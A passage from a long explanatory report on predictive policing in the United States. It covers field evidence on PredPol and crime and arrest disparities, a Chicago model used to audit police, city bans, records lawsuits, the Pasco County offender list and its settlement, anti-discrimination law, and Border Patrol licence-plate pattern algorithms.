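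A street corner might have ranked 20th in its district under the old method and 30th under the new one. Before the change, it would have been on the officers' map. Afterwards, the old method would still have listed it, but officers no longer received that list and had no instruction to go there. Jabri compared many such boxes before and after the change to estimate the effect of sending the map while holding the forecast risk roughly constant. The boxes that dropped off the map presumably had relatively little burglary, so Jabri also adjusted for each box's crime history and for changes over time in each district.

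Serious crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, where a box is one square for one shift. This was about 30% of the average of 9.3, but the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 6 incidents. Crime did not seem to move to neighboring squares, since it fell by about 5 incidents from an average of 25 when the eight surrounding squares were included. A November 2021 version of the paper had already reported a fall in serious crime.

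Jabri checked the result with a different method, comparing boxes that narrowly made the map with boxes that narrowly missed it. The company kept its risk scores secret, so Jabri trained a neural network to reconstruct them. The comparison suggested that crime fell by 64%, which is hard to believe when officers only visited the boxes between calls. Both methods indicate that crime fell, but the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

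Arrests did not fall equally for everyone. The table shows how many arrests Jabri estimated would have happened per 1,000 boxes if officers had not received the map, and how the map changed that number:

| | Black: without map | Black: change | White: without map | White: change | p-value for the racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violence, inside the box | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.41 | −0.34 | 0.085 |
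| Serious violence, box and surroundings | 1.95 | +0.47 | 0.94 | −0.64 | 0.019 |
| Serious property crime, inside the box | 1.27 | −0.89 | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.64 |

For serious violence, the disparity grew mainly because police arrested fewer white people. The changes for Black people were small enough to be due to chance, so this study does not show that the boxes caused a large increase in arrests of Black people for violence. For property crime, arrests seemed to fall for both groups, with no clear difference between them. The estimate that white arrests fell by 100% reflects how few arrests there were.

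Traffic arrests followed a different pattern. Arrests of Black people seem to have risen, while the changes for white and Hispanic people were indistinguishable from zero, and the racial gap was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Officers have a lot of discretion over whom to pull over, so this fits the fear that an officer sent to look for car thieves will stop other drivers.

The figures for violence have at least two possible explanations. Patrols may have deterred more white offenders than Black ones, or officers may have become more likely to arrest Black suspects for the crimes that still happened. Arrest counts can't show which is right, though the jurisdiction's records of suspects' and victims' race might help. Jabri's comparison shows what happened when officers received a map. Unlike the Los Angeles comparison, it doesn't show whether the software's map was worse than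 a sergeant's would have been. The disparity might have been the same if a sergeant had sent the same officers to the same corner.

The jurisdiction kept no record of where patrol cars went. Calls about shots fired roughly doubled in the boxes, and Jabri inferred from this that officers visited them. The inference is indirect but plausible, because officers may have heard gunfire themselves or residents may have been more willing to report it with police nearby.

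Those calls went into the next forecasts, so a box with more of them would tend to look riskier. The forecasts also included serious crimes, which fell, and that would make the same box look safer. The forecasts did not use traffic incidents. The field evidence suggests that feedback can raise or lower a box's predicted risk, depending on which records the software uses, but most of the simulations had left out deterrence.

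### Turning the forecast on the police

PredPol's critics and defenders both treated its forecast as something that might direct police to a neighbourhood, whereas in 2022 a University of Chicago team led by Ishanu Chattopadhyay used a forecast to look for neighbourhoods that police neglected. Jany (2022) reported in *Researchers use AI to predict crime, biased policing in major U.S. cities* that the team had found worse police protection in poorer areas of eight cities.

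The model divided Chicago into squares about 1,000 feet wide and predicted violent and property crime in each about a week ahead. It learned from past records how events in one square tended to precede events in others, including distant ones. Jany gave its accuracy as roughly 90%, but that figure is an *area under the curve*. It means that, given one square and day with a crime and another without, the model gives the first a higher risk about 90% of the time. That is a good result, but when the model flagged a square in Chicago as likely to have a crime, it was right less than half the time.

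The evidence of bias came from a simulation, not from the model's mistakes. The team also trained the model to predict arrests, then raised the recorded crime rate by 10% in the simulation and looked at the arrests it predicted a week later. Chattopadhyay called the model a "digital twin" of urban environments, on which one could test such changes. Predicted arrests rose by 15% to 18% in wealthy areas and fell by about 36% in the rest of the city. The researchers concluded that when crime rises, police concentrate on wealthy neighbourhoods and draw resources away from poor ones.

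A simulation of this kind shows which changes usually follow others in the records, not what would happen if crime really rose. A fall of more than a third in arrests after a 10% rise in crime is also suspiciously large. The team therefore looked for the same pattern in the raw data. Between 2014 and 2017, crime rose from February to the summer by a broadly similar percentage in rich and poor areas, but arrests per crime rose in the rich areas and fell elsewhere.

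This supports the finding but not necessarily the explanation. The team acknowledged that it had no data on where police were. Chicago's wealthy areas include the Loop and the Near North Side, which have many shops, and a shoplifter held by a security guard is much easier to arrest than a burglar who has already left. If summer brings more shoppers and more shoplifting, arrests per crime could rise there even if no officers left poor neighbourhoods. Victims and witnesses who distrust the police may also be less willing to help them make arrests.

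The evidence from the other seven cities is weaker than news reports implied, because the team had no arrest data for them. After a simulated rise in crime, the model predicted fewer recorded crimes in poorer areas, which the team took as another sign that police had moved away. But the team had deliberately chosen crimes that mostly come to light whether or not an officer is nearby. If they do, a fall in recorded crime is weak evidence of where officers went.

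Chattopadhyay wanted outsiders to use the model to audit the police, and *Watching the Watchers* presents it as a way to hold governments to account. His team warned against treating the results as a reason to send more officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This position is hard to maintain because a police chief who is told that poor areas get too little enforcement might well increase it. Papachristos (2022), in *The promises and perils of crime prediction*, accepted that the tool predicted crime more accurately but cautioned that misuse of the findings could do more harm than good. He had reason to be wary because Chicago's police had turned his own research on victims into a list they used to look for suspects.

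Police can both neglect and over-police a poor neighbourhood, because the two claims can concern different crimes. The Chicago model counted only arrests for violence and property crime, while the Oakland study counted only drug crimes. Officers can search young men in a neighbourhood for marijuana and still fail to make an arrest after a burglary there.

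## Cancellations and bans in American cities, 2018 to 2026

The Los Angeles police had dropped PredPol, and at least three American cities had banned predictive policing, before The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) described the software's leaked forecasts. Departments gave several reasons for abandoning these tools, including racial bias.

| City | What ended | When | Reason given |
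|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz, California | Predictive policing programme | 2017 | Conflict with residents |
| New Orleans | Palantir's system | 2018 | City did not renew the contract |
| Hagerstown, Maryland | Crime forecasting software | 2018 | Skewed data and poor results |
| Los Angeles | PredPol | April 2020 | Cost |
| Pittsburgh | Hot-spot forecasting pilot | June 2020 | Concerns about racial bias |

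### Brennan Center v. New York City Police Department

People who are arrested rarely learn whether the officer was acting on a software forecast. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Markup that its members are not informed when prediction software leads to charges. Much of what outsiders know about these tools comes from lawsuits under public records laws.

In June 2016 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked the New York police for records about predictive policing. It sought emails with vendors, the rules for using the technology, the data and algorithms, past uses and any audits. The police refused the whole request, saying the records would reveal non-routine investigative techniques, and the Brennan Center sued that December.

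In the New York Supreme Court case *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (2017), the police opposed releasing notes by Evan Levine, an assistant commissioner who had developed the department's own forecasting tool. They argued that if his notes on how the tool weighted its data became public, anyone who could program would be able to make the same predictions from public databases, which would put officers at risk. They also wanted to withhold the results of a trial of three commercial products, arguing that publication might harm the vendors and discourage other companies from demonstrating their products.

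Judge Barbara Jaffe rejected most of these arguments. She found that the official who had described the harm to vendors had no evident expertise in their market, and she called his prediction that other companies would stay away "fatally speculative". The police had also offered no expert evidence that releasing past forecasts would endanger their computer systems. She ordered them to hand over the vendor emails, Levine's notes and the forecasts, and to show her the trial results privately so that she could decide what to release. The Brennan Center did not get the crime data that went into the model. It had asked for the data only late in the case, when it dropped its request for the algorithm, and Jaffe told it to file a new request.

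The past forecasts were probably the most important records in the case, since they would have shown which neighbourhoods the tool flagged most often. But according to the Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Timeline* (2021), a police official swore in April 2019 that the tool did not "store, maintain, or recreate past output predictions", so the department could not supply most of them. The police also could not have checked the missing forecasts for racial disparities.

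In March 2019 the police produced 1,397 disorganised pages, which contained far more about the three vendors than about the department's own model. The vendors were PredPol, Azavea, which made HunchLab, and Keystats, a small data company from just outside the city. Azavea had asked for the locations of schools, subway entrances, pawn shops, methadone clinics and mental health facilities, among other places. Some of these may be more common in poor or minority neighbourhoods, and a model can pick up that association even though the locations do not record residents' race.

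The documents also show that a fair comparison was hard to run. The police told each company to choose five squares, 300 feet wide, for every precinct, shift and type of crime, using a grid the police had drawn. PredPol wanted to draw its own grid, and complained that the police's version required forecasts for squares with practically no chance of a crime. A fixed grid can also split a cluster of crimes between two squares, which makes a forecast look worse than it is. But this problem affects every company, and the police refused to change the grid for PredPol because they wanted to evaluate all three companies equally.

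PredPol withdrew from the New York police trial less than three weeks after it began, saying work with the department was no longer a "strategic fit". The trial ended on 6 June 2016, after about 40 days, although the police had planned for 45 to 90. The department then chose to rely on its own algorithm instead of buying one.

### The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's lawsuit

In Los Angeles, delay obstructed a request for records about Operation LASER, the programme that scored "chronic offenders". The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group that opposes police surveillance, made the request in May 2017. It asked for the grant applications, the criteria for choosing people, a list of the databases that Palantir's software searched, and every bulletin the police had made about a chronic offender.

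State law gave the police ten days to respond. They took almost four weeks and then asked for another fourteen days, according to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Verified CPRA Petition*. In July they promised the records by the 29th, but they had sent nothing when the coalition sued in February 2018. In the correspondence attached to the petition, the police never argued that the records were exempt.

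The lawsuit produced documents dated October 2017, which The Appeal described in *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir*. Analysts had to maintain at least 12 bulletins on high-scoring people and identify five to ten others as "back ups". Each week, they replaced anyone now in custody. Because the minimum was fixed, a quiet division would have to list people whose scores might not have qualified them in a busier one. The documents called the people on the bulletins "not suspects but persons of interest", yet specialised units had to report their progress in dealing with them.

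The documents also showed that the police had changed the scoring formula. The old version gave a person five points for having any violent crime on record, while the new one gave five points for each violent crime arrest. A man with three such arrests would get 15 points for them instead of five. The police also began adding five points for each incident involving a gun in the past two years. The weight given to police stops had been a serious flaw in the old formula. These changes reduced that weight relative to other factors, but stops still earned points.

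Dennis Kato, a deputy police chief, told The Intercept (2018) how someone could get off the list: "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list." But officers had instructions to look for opportunities to stop the people on it. Kato conceded it was not "an ideal system", but he expected the programme, then in 16 divisions, to cover the whole city by early 2019.

That expansion did not happen. In August 2018, after a request from the coalition, the civilian commission that oversees the police asked the department's inspector general to review LASER and PredPol, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The review came out in March 2019, and the police chief ended LASER the following month. The documents do not prove that the lawsuit caused this, but they gave the coalition specific rules to criticise while the commission was deciding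 what to do.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sued again in 2021, seeking the police's emails with PredPol founder Jeffrey Brantingham, a UCLA professor. The coalition's *Stop LAPD Spying Sues LAPD for Communications with Widely Condemned UCLA Professor* (2021) reports that the police found more than 1,690 records but refused to release any, because reviewing them would be "unduly burdensome". The coalition had also learned from a separate request that UCLA's foundation had bought a stake in PredPol.

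### Cost, poor results and bias

Los Angeles kept using PredPol for a year after it ended LASER. In April 2019 the police chief, Michel Moore, resisted calls to suspend PredPol. "We can't throw the baby out with the bath water," he said, as Courthouse News reported. He told the commission that officers would be at a disadvantage without the software.

On 15 April 2020 Moore ended the programme with immediate effect. In a memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, he cited the city's financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, which had led the mayor to freeze new contracts. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition rejected this explanation and credited "the community rising up".

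The timing supports Moore's explanation, since the memo came in the first weeks of the pandemic, when every city department had orders to cut spending. But activists and the inspector general had probably made PredPol easier to cut. The police had known for a year that they could not show whether it reduced crime, and Moore said continuing would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. There is little sign that the police had come to believe the software was biased. In the same month, they announced a strategy called Data-Driven Community-Focused Policing, which the coalition regards as a continuation of the same approach.

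Hagerstown had a more technical reason for cancelling its $15,000-a-year service. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the defence lawyers' association NACDL, says that a study commissioned by the police found the software ineffective and found that crimes reported at a police station had distorted the forecasts. Presumably, when victims reported crimes in person, the database recorded the station as the location, creating a false cluster of crimes there. This error had nothing to do with race, but a department that had not looked for it could easily have trusted the forecasts.

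Pittsburgh suspended its programme in June 2020 after concerns about racial bias, and the mayor, Bill Peduto, had no plans to restart it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had developed the tool, which used crime data and emergency calls to forecast hot spots. This was probably the trial in which some 20,000 patrols had led to only four arrests. If so, the patrols cannot have produced a large racial disparity in arrests, though residents could still object to being watched.

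In 2011, Santa Cruz became one of the first cities to adopt predictive policing. Its police dropped the software in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief and promised a more community-focused approach. Mills later told the city council that predictive policing had been shown "to put officers in conflict with communities rather than working with the communities", according to KQED. His objection would apply even to accurate forecasts if officers treated everyone in a flagged area as a suspect.

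In early 2018 The Verge reported that New Orleans had been using Palantir's system with little public knowledge, and within weeks the mayor's office said the contract would not continue. The decision followed public criticism, but it was not an official finding that the system was biased or ineffective.

### What the city laws cover

On 23 June 2020, a month after the murder of George Floyd, Santa Cruz's council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing and scheduled the final vote for 11 August. Pittsburgh, New Orleans and Oakland passed their own laws over the next seven months. Santa Cruz police had not used the technology for about three years, and Pittsburgh and New Orleans had already ended their best-known programmes, so the laws did more to prevent future purchases than to stop existing patrols.

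The Santa Cruz and Pittsburgh laws differ in what they cover and how firmly they forbid it. The Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020) described that city's ordinance as a ban on using data to predict where crimes may occur. Pittsburgh's bill, as introduced, was broader. According to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pittsburgh City Council introduces police facial recognition, predictive policing ban*, it covered any program or device for predicting "information or trends on crime or criminality", whether past or future. This includes lists of people as well as maps of places. Because the definition mentions past crime, it arguably also covers software that estimates how many burglaries went unreported.

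Pittsburgh weakened the bill before passing it. PublicSource reported that the final version requires the police to get the council's approval before acquiring or using the technology, except in "an emergency situation". Eight members voted for it in September 2020, and one abstained because he was not familiar with the recent amendments. Ricky Burgess voted for it but called it little more than "window dressing" for the Black community, according to *Mayor Peduto to sign legislation restricting facial recognition in Pittsburgh* (Davidson, 2020). He had a point, since a future council could approve the same kind of tool by an ordinary vote. But the police would at least have to ask for it in public, which New Orleans had not required before it used Palantir.

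The Santa Cruz ban also left some room for the city to reconsider. Chief Mills supported keeping the technology out "until such time that it can be peer reviewed and scientifically proven". PredPol already had a peer-reviewed trial in Los Angeles, but that trial did not show that its maps reduced crime more than an analyst's. A city that wants to use such a test needs to decide what must be proven, because a product might achieve better forecasts, less crime or equal treatment without achieving the other two.

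Oakland, whose drug records Lum and Isaac had used to test PredPol's algorithm, banned predictive policing technology in January 2021. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) added the ban to a law that already regulated police surveillance equipment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considered this stronger than a ban alone because the police also need permission for surveillance technology that the city has not banned. If a vendor insisted that its new product was not predictive policing, the police might still need approval before buying it.

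In December 2020 the New Orleans city council voted 6–1 to ban predictive policing, facial recognition, software that tracks people by their characteristics, and devices that intercept mobile phone signals, according to WWNO's *City Council Bans Police From Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). The city has since relaxed part of that law. In early 2022 Councilman Green proposed allowing all four technologies again. He then replaced that plan with a narrower one, which let the police use facial recognition for specific crimes but kept the ban on predictive policing, Police1 reported.

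New Orleans' experience with facial recognition shows that a ban may achieve little if nobody checks whether the police obey it. *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, an article in The Lens, says the council passed the 2020 law a month after the outlet revealed that police were using facial recognition, despite years of denials. The council later relaxed the rules, but *Project Dystopia*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, says the police broke even the relaxed rules by using a private group's live facial recognition cameras. The council then considered legalising the practice. There is no comparable evidence that the police broke the ban on predictive policing, but forecasts are easier to hide than cameras, especially if the software does not save them.

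### From PredPol to ResourceRouter

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a company best known for ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved to take over its patents and customers. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab from Azavea in 2018, so the two best-known American rivals in place-based prediction ended up with the same owner.

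HunchLab became the basis for ResourceRouter, which SoundThinking sells as a tool for planning patrols. The company says the software uses no personal information. That would rule out a list like Chicago's, but not maps skewed by uneven crime reporting, since PredPol did not use personal information either.

The new name could matter in cities with bans. A police department might argue that software for planning patrols is not predictive policing, particularly if the law does not define the term carefully. That argument would be difficult to make under Pittsburgh's original wording, which depended on what the software did, not what the vendor called it.

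## Lawsuits in the United States, 2020 to 2026

In Pasco County, Florida, four residents sued over a list that had led sheriff's deputies to visit their homes repeatedly. The sheriff settled before trial, so no court decided whether the visits were lawful, and the case did not depend on race. Lawsuits that allege racial discrimination are harder to win because the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids only intentional discrimination.

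### The Pasco County list

Chris Nocco became sheriff in 2011 and introduced "intelligence-led policing", which he hoped would stop crimes before they happened. *Targeted*, a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation, reported that his office listed people it considered likely to break the law, based on arrest histories, unspecified intelligence and analysts' own decisions. Arrests raised a person's score even if prosecutors later dropped the charges. According to a legal petition published by the SPLC, a civil rights group, the criteria also included alleged gang membership and appearing in incident reports, even as a victim or witness. About 1,800 people met the criteria at any one time. The office put the top 100 on its list of "prolific offenders" and kept them in the programme for at least two years.

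Being robbed could therefore move a resident closer to being put on the list. In Chicago, a person's score also rose if they were a victim of violence, but that model was partly meant to predict who would be shot. Counting a victim's report toward a list of offenders is harder to justify.

Deputies then made "prolific offender checks" at people's homes. The first story in the series, republished as the Center for Health Journalism's *Targeted, Part One*, counted more than 12,500 checks since September 2015. At least one in ten of the people listed were under 18. Deputies went to the home of one teenager, Rio Wojtecki, at least 21 times in about five months, although he already had a juvenile probation officer. They also looked for him at his gym and at the car dealership where his mother worked. More than once they acknowledged that he wasn't getting into trouble but said they had to keep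 checking because he was a target.

Families who did not cooperate could be fined under the county's property code. *Order* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, lists some of the alleged violations. Deputies cited Tammy Heilman, whose son was on the list, for missing mailbox numbers, a cinder block in her front yard and chickens in the back. They cited two other parents, Darlene Deegan and Robert Jones, for long grass. One deputy told Heilman that if people in her house were committing crimes, the sheriff's direction was "for every single violation that person commits, to enforce it upon them".

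Internal records suggest that some deputies wanted to drive people out. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an announcement by the residents' lawyers, quotes an email in which a deputy wrote that the aim was to make people "move away or go to prison". A deputy who handled code citations boasted in his performance review that he had helped get people evicted from 13 addresses.

The sheriff's office said it was trying to connect past offenders with services. In 2022 a spokeswoman credited the programme with reducing crime and said "we will not apologize", as quoted in Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). The Tampa Bay Times had found that property crime fell by about as much elsewhere in the area. The office replied, in the newspaper's *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*, that neighbouring forces used the same approach,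 so the regional fall was a sign of success. One neighbouring sheriff said he identified prolific offenders and sometimes checked on them. But if every force in the area had used the approach, the figures could not show whether it worked, because there would be no area without it to compare.

The office also kept a list of schoolchildren it thought might "fall into a life of crime". The Tampa Bay Times' *Pasco’s sheriff uses grades and abuse histories* reported that the criteria included a D or F grade and a history of being abused. Neither the children nor their parents knew about the list. The US Justice Department later settled with the county's school district over its treatment of disabled students, including referrals to the police. SPLC's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement* noted that the settlement did not directly address the sheriff's programme.

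### Taylor v. Nocco

Heilman, Deegan, Jones and Dalanea Taylor, who had been on the list herself, sued in March 2021. Their lawyers came from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. The Institute for Justice's *Complaint* (2021) argued that the government cannot punish people, or their friends and families, for crimes they haven't committed. Judge Steven Merryday ruled on the claims in stages:

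| Claim | Argument | Result before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | The office singled out listed people and their families | Dismissed, March 2022 |
| Fourth Amendment | The checks were unreasonable searches and seizures | Left for trial |
| First Amendment | The office interfered with family life | Left for trial for the three parents; Taylor lost |
| Procedural due process | Nobody gave notice or a hearing before listing people | Left for trial |
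| Substantive due process | The office punished parents for their children's conduct | Sheriff won, August 2024 |

The Fourth Amendment claim was difficult because police, like anyone else, may walk up to a front door and knock. Merryday held that they need only a legitimate purpose to do so, and he found nothing unconstitutional on the face of the sheriff's written policies. The residents therefore had to prove that deputies had a custom of going further, for example by making people feel they could not end a visit. The evidence was mixed. Deputies had come at night and threatened citations, but some had apologised for the checks, and the residents had sometimes cooperated without complaint. Some of the visits followed calls about crimes within the families, and Deegan had once called to report her son.

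The sheriff also argued that the case was largely moot because he had already stopped the checks, which fell from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022. He said he had stopped them because of staff shortages and the fentanyl problem. But in January 2023 his office started a list of "focused offenders" instead. The new programme had no algorithm or objective scoring, which gave the police more discretion over whom to list. It still allowed checks, though not random ones. Merryday did not accept that the dispute was over, because a sheriff can easily revive a policy he has ended.

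The two sides settled in December 2024, just before trial. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), a sheriffs' insurance fund paid the four residents $105,000. The sheriff stated that he had "absolutely and unambiguously" ended the prolific offender designations and the repeated visits without suspicion, and promised not to return to a substantially similar process. The agreement provides for the court to keep jurisdiction to enforce it.

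Wilson's announcement says the sheriff admitted violating the Constitution in three ways. The agreement comes close to that. It states that checks at the residents' homes went beyond what any visitor may do, "directly and substantially interfered" with their family relationships, and interfered with their liberty interests. But the sheriff denies liability in the agreement, which is written as a compromise of disputed claims. The concessions could embarrass another police force with a similar list, but they do not bind other courts as a ruling would.

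The residents did not claim that the sheriff had chosen them because of race. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco* explains that their equal protection claim failed because listed people and their relatives were not a "suspect class", a group such as a racial minority whose unequal treatment requires strong justification. The court also declined to recognise a fundamental right to be free from arrest. The residents' stronger claims concerned what deputies did at the door, and people of any race could have made them.

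### Proving intent

Members of a racial minority would have been a suspect class, but they would have had to prove that the sheriff meant to treat them differently. The Supreme Court established this rule in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a verbal test for police recruits in Washington, DC. Black applicants failed the test about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that this disparity did not by itself violate the Constitution, because nobody had shown that officials used the test to exclude Black people.

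Even very strong statistics may not be enough to win a discrimination claim. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After the researchers adjusted for 39 other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against him, 5 to 4, because the study did not prove that anyone in his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

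The Court had also held, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), that knowing about a disparity does not amount to discriminatory intent. Officials must have chosen a policy at least partly because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. This makes forecasting software hard to challenge. Chicago's police, for example, could answer any complaint about the race of the people they scored highest by saying they only wanted to predict shootings. A department has probably not shown discriminatory intent either if it learns that its maps concentrate on Black neighbourhoods but keeps using them because it believes they reduce burglary.

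Plaintiffs can still win if they find evidence of officials' intent. In *Floyd v. City of New York*, commanders had told officers to stop "the right people". A lawsuit over software might rely on emails showing that a department added drug arrests to a model to justify patrols it already wanted in a Black neighbourhood. Such evidence is likely to be rare, partly because the people who choose the data, design the model and send out the patrols may work for different organisations.

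### Title VI and disparate impact

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including most large police departments. For decades the Justice Department's regulations under Title VI also covered disparate impact, which the Constitution does not. An investigator first had to show that a particular practice burdened one racial group more than others. The police could then defend the practice by showing that it served an important and legitimate purpose. Even then, it could still be unlawful if another practice would serve that purpose nearly as well with less racial disparity.

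This test suited predictive policing much better than a search for intent did. An investigator could have asked a department why it hadn't tried a modest version of the racial correction that researchers tested in Indianapolis. The department could have replied that the correction would take patrols away from victims, and the two sides would then have argued about evidence.

The regulations' main weakness was that only the government could enforce them. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which concerned Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Residents could complain to the Justice Department, but they could not make it investigate, sue or start proceedings to cut off funds. In January 2024, a group of Democrats in Congress urged the department to stop funding predictive policing unless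 it could ensure that the tools had no discriminatory effect.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The next month the Justice Department moved to drop its cases against the Minneapolis and Louisville police, and accused the previous administration of wrongly equating statistical disparities with intentional discrimination. In December 2025 the department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations without inviting public comment. It argued that the law prohibits only intentional discrimination and that the old rules pushed organisations to consider race to avoid liability. Civil rights groups objected that officials seldom record a racist motive, so statistics may be the only way to detect one.

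The change took effect immediately, so a resident complaining to the department in 2026 about a forecast's racial effect could no longer rely on those regulations. Some state laws are broader. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets individuals sue state and local government over policies with a racially discriminatory effect, which *Sandoval* prevents them from doing under Title VI.

### Whether a forecast can justify a stop

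Someone stopped because of a forecast can also argue, regardless of race, that the police had too little reason for the stop. An officer needs reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts suggesting that this particular person is involved in a crime. A hunch is not enough, but courts have never set a numerical threshold.

The leading case on location is *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000). Sam Wardlow was standing in a part of Chicago known for drug dealing when he saw a line of police cars and ran. Officers caught him and found a handgun. The Supreme Court upheld the stop. It held that being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop but can count along with other facts, which here included Wardlow's running away without provocation. Four justices disagreed about the stop. Justice Stevens wrote that some innocent people, especially minorities and residents of high-crime areas, have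 reason to fear the police and might run because of it.

The Court did not say how much crime makes an area "high-crime" or how large the area may be. Supporters of forecasts can argue that software would improve on current practice, in which a judge often has only the officer's word. New York officers had ticked the box for a high-crime area about equally often wherever they were. A forecast covers roughly a block for a single shift, and a court can compare it with what later happened there. Taking location into account is also reasonable. Suppose a man looking into parked cars has a 2% chance of being a thief on an average street. If the ratio of thieves to innocent people doing this is four times as high in the forecast area, his chance there is about 7.5%.

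Forecasts usually estimate crimes per place, not per person. An area outside a railway station may have four times as many thefts as a quiet street because it has four times as many people, in which case the forecast gives no extra reason to suspect any of them. A forecast of car theft is also no reason to search a pedestrian for drugs. Even in an area correctly ranked as high-risk, the predicted crime usually doesn't happen, yet everyone who lives there would have less protection from police stops. If the data contain a feedback loop, officers could also use the results of past suspicion to justify more suspicion.

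Judges disagreed about these arguments in *United States v. Curry* (2020), although the case did not depend on an algorithm. Officers were patrolling a Richmond, Virginia, housing complex because of recent violence when they heard gunshots. They stopped several men walking nearby, one of whom had a gun. A federal appeals court ruled the stop unlawful because the officers had no reason to suspect those men in particular. In dissent, Judge Wilkinson wrote that the decision would damage predictive policing, which he thought could protect poor neighbourhoods. Judge Thacker replied that a prediction is only as good as its data, and warned that biased policing could produce data that leads to more biased policing.

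The case for admitting a forecast would be strongest if the forecast covered the crime in question, had a published success rate, and was used only to support something the officer saw. A defendant would also need access to the data and past results to challenge it. New York's police had told a court that their tool did not save its past forecasts, which would make such a challenge almost impossible.

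### The Border Patrol and travel patterns

The US Border Patrol uses a different kind of forecast, which picks out vehicles by where they have been. In November 2025, the Associated Press revealed how it works in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025). Cameras, some of them hidden in traffic barrels, photograph licence plates and record the time and place. An algorithm flags unusual journeys for an analyst, such as a quick trip to the border region and back or a route that seems to avoid a checkpoint. Agents may then ask local police to find a reason to stop the car.

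The agency's surveillance extends well beyond the border. It has put cameras near Detroit and Phoenix, and has access to license plate readers run by the Drug Enforcement Administration. For a time it could also use at least 1,600 cameras that Flock Safety, a private company, ran in 22 states. Police call stops based on federal tips "whisper stops" because the official reports tend to conceal the tip. Former officials said the agency had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its hidden cameras.

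In February 2025, after a request from the Border Patrol, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. He was carrying parcels from Latino communities in South Carolina to Mexico. Officers found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the money and the truck. His employer estimated that the case cost $20,000 in legal fees.

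The stop would be hard to challenge. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that police may stop a driver for any traffic offence, even if they want to investigate something else. Almost every driver eventually commits a minor offence, so police can stop someone an algorithm has flagged and cite the offence as the legal reason. They may never have to show that the federal tip gave them reasonable suspicion.

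Alek Schott's case may force a court to consider the tip. In 2022, he drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight in a hotel and went to a business meeting with a colleague. A sheriff's deputy stopped him on the way home for supposedly drifting out of his lane, but dashcam video later showed that he had not, according to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025). Officers said a drug dog had reacted to his truck. They held him for more than an hour and found nothing. Schott sued, with lawyers from the Institute for Justice, and the case was still pending in November 2025.

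If a judge accepts that Schott committed no traffic offence, the police will need another justification for the stop. They may rely on another agency's tip only if that agency itself had reasonable suspicion, and an overnight business trip seems very weak grounds for suspicion. The government could cite *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), in which the Supreme Court allowed a Border Patrol agent to combine several innocent-looking facts, including the driver's use of a back road that bypassed a checkpoint. But that agent had watched the driver himself and could explain in court what each fact meant to him, whereas nobody outside the agency knows how the algorithm defines a suspicious route.

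### Who the Border Patrol stops

Nobody has published the number of drivers stopped because of these tips, or their race, so researchers can't calculate a hit rate for each group. Officials have given conflicting accounts of how often the stops succeed. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that 85% of his stops found contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another region knew of no successful stop based on licence-plate patterns alone. After searching Schott's truck, the deputy remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", though he may have meant all his searches, not only those that followed a tip.

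An invented example shows why 85% would be remarkable for an algorithm working alone. Suppose it monitors a million drivers, 1,000 of them smugglers, and flags 90% of the smugglers and 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 smugglers and 9,990 innocent drivers, so its positive predictive value is about 8%. To reach 85%, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent driver in 6,300. The agent more likely picked the most promising cases from a much longer list, or used other information as well.

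There is no public evidence that the algorithm uses ethnicity, but the rules could still burden Hispanic drivers disproportionately, because trips to the border region are most common among people who live, work or have relatives there, many of them Hispanic. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Supreme Court held that Border Patrol agents could treat apparent Mexican ancestry as one relevant factor in deciding whether to stop a driver near the border, although it could not justify a stop by itself.

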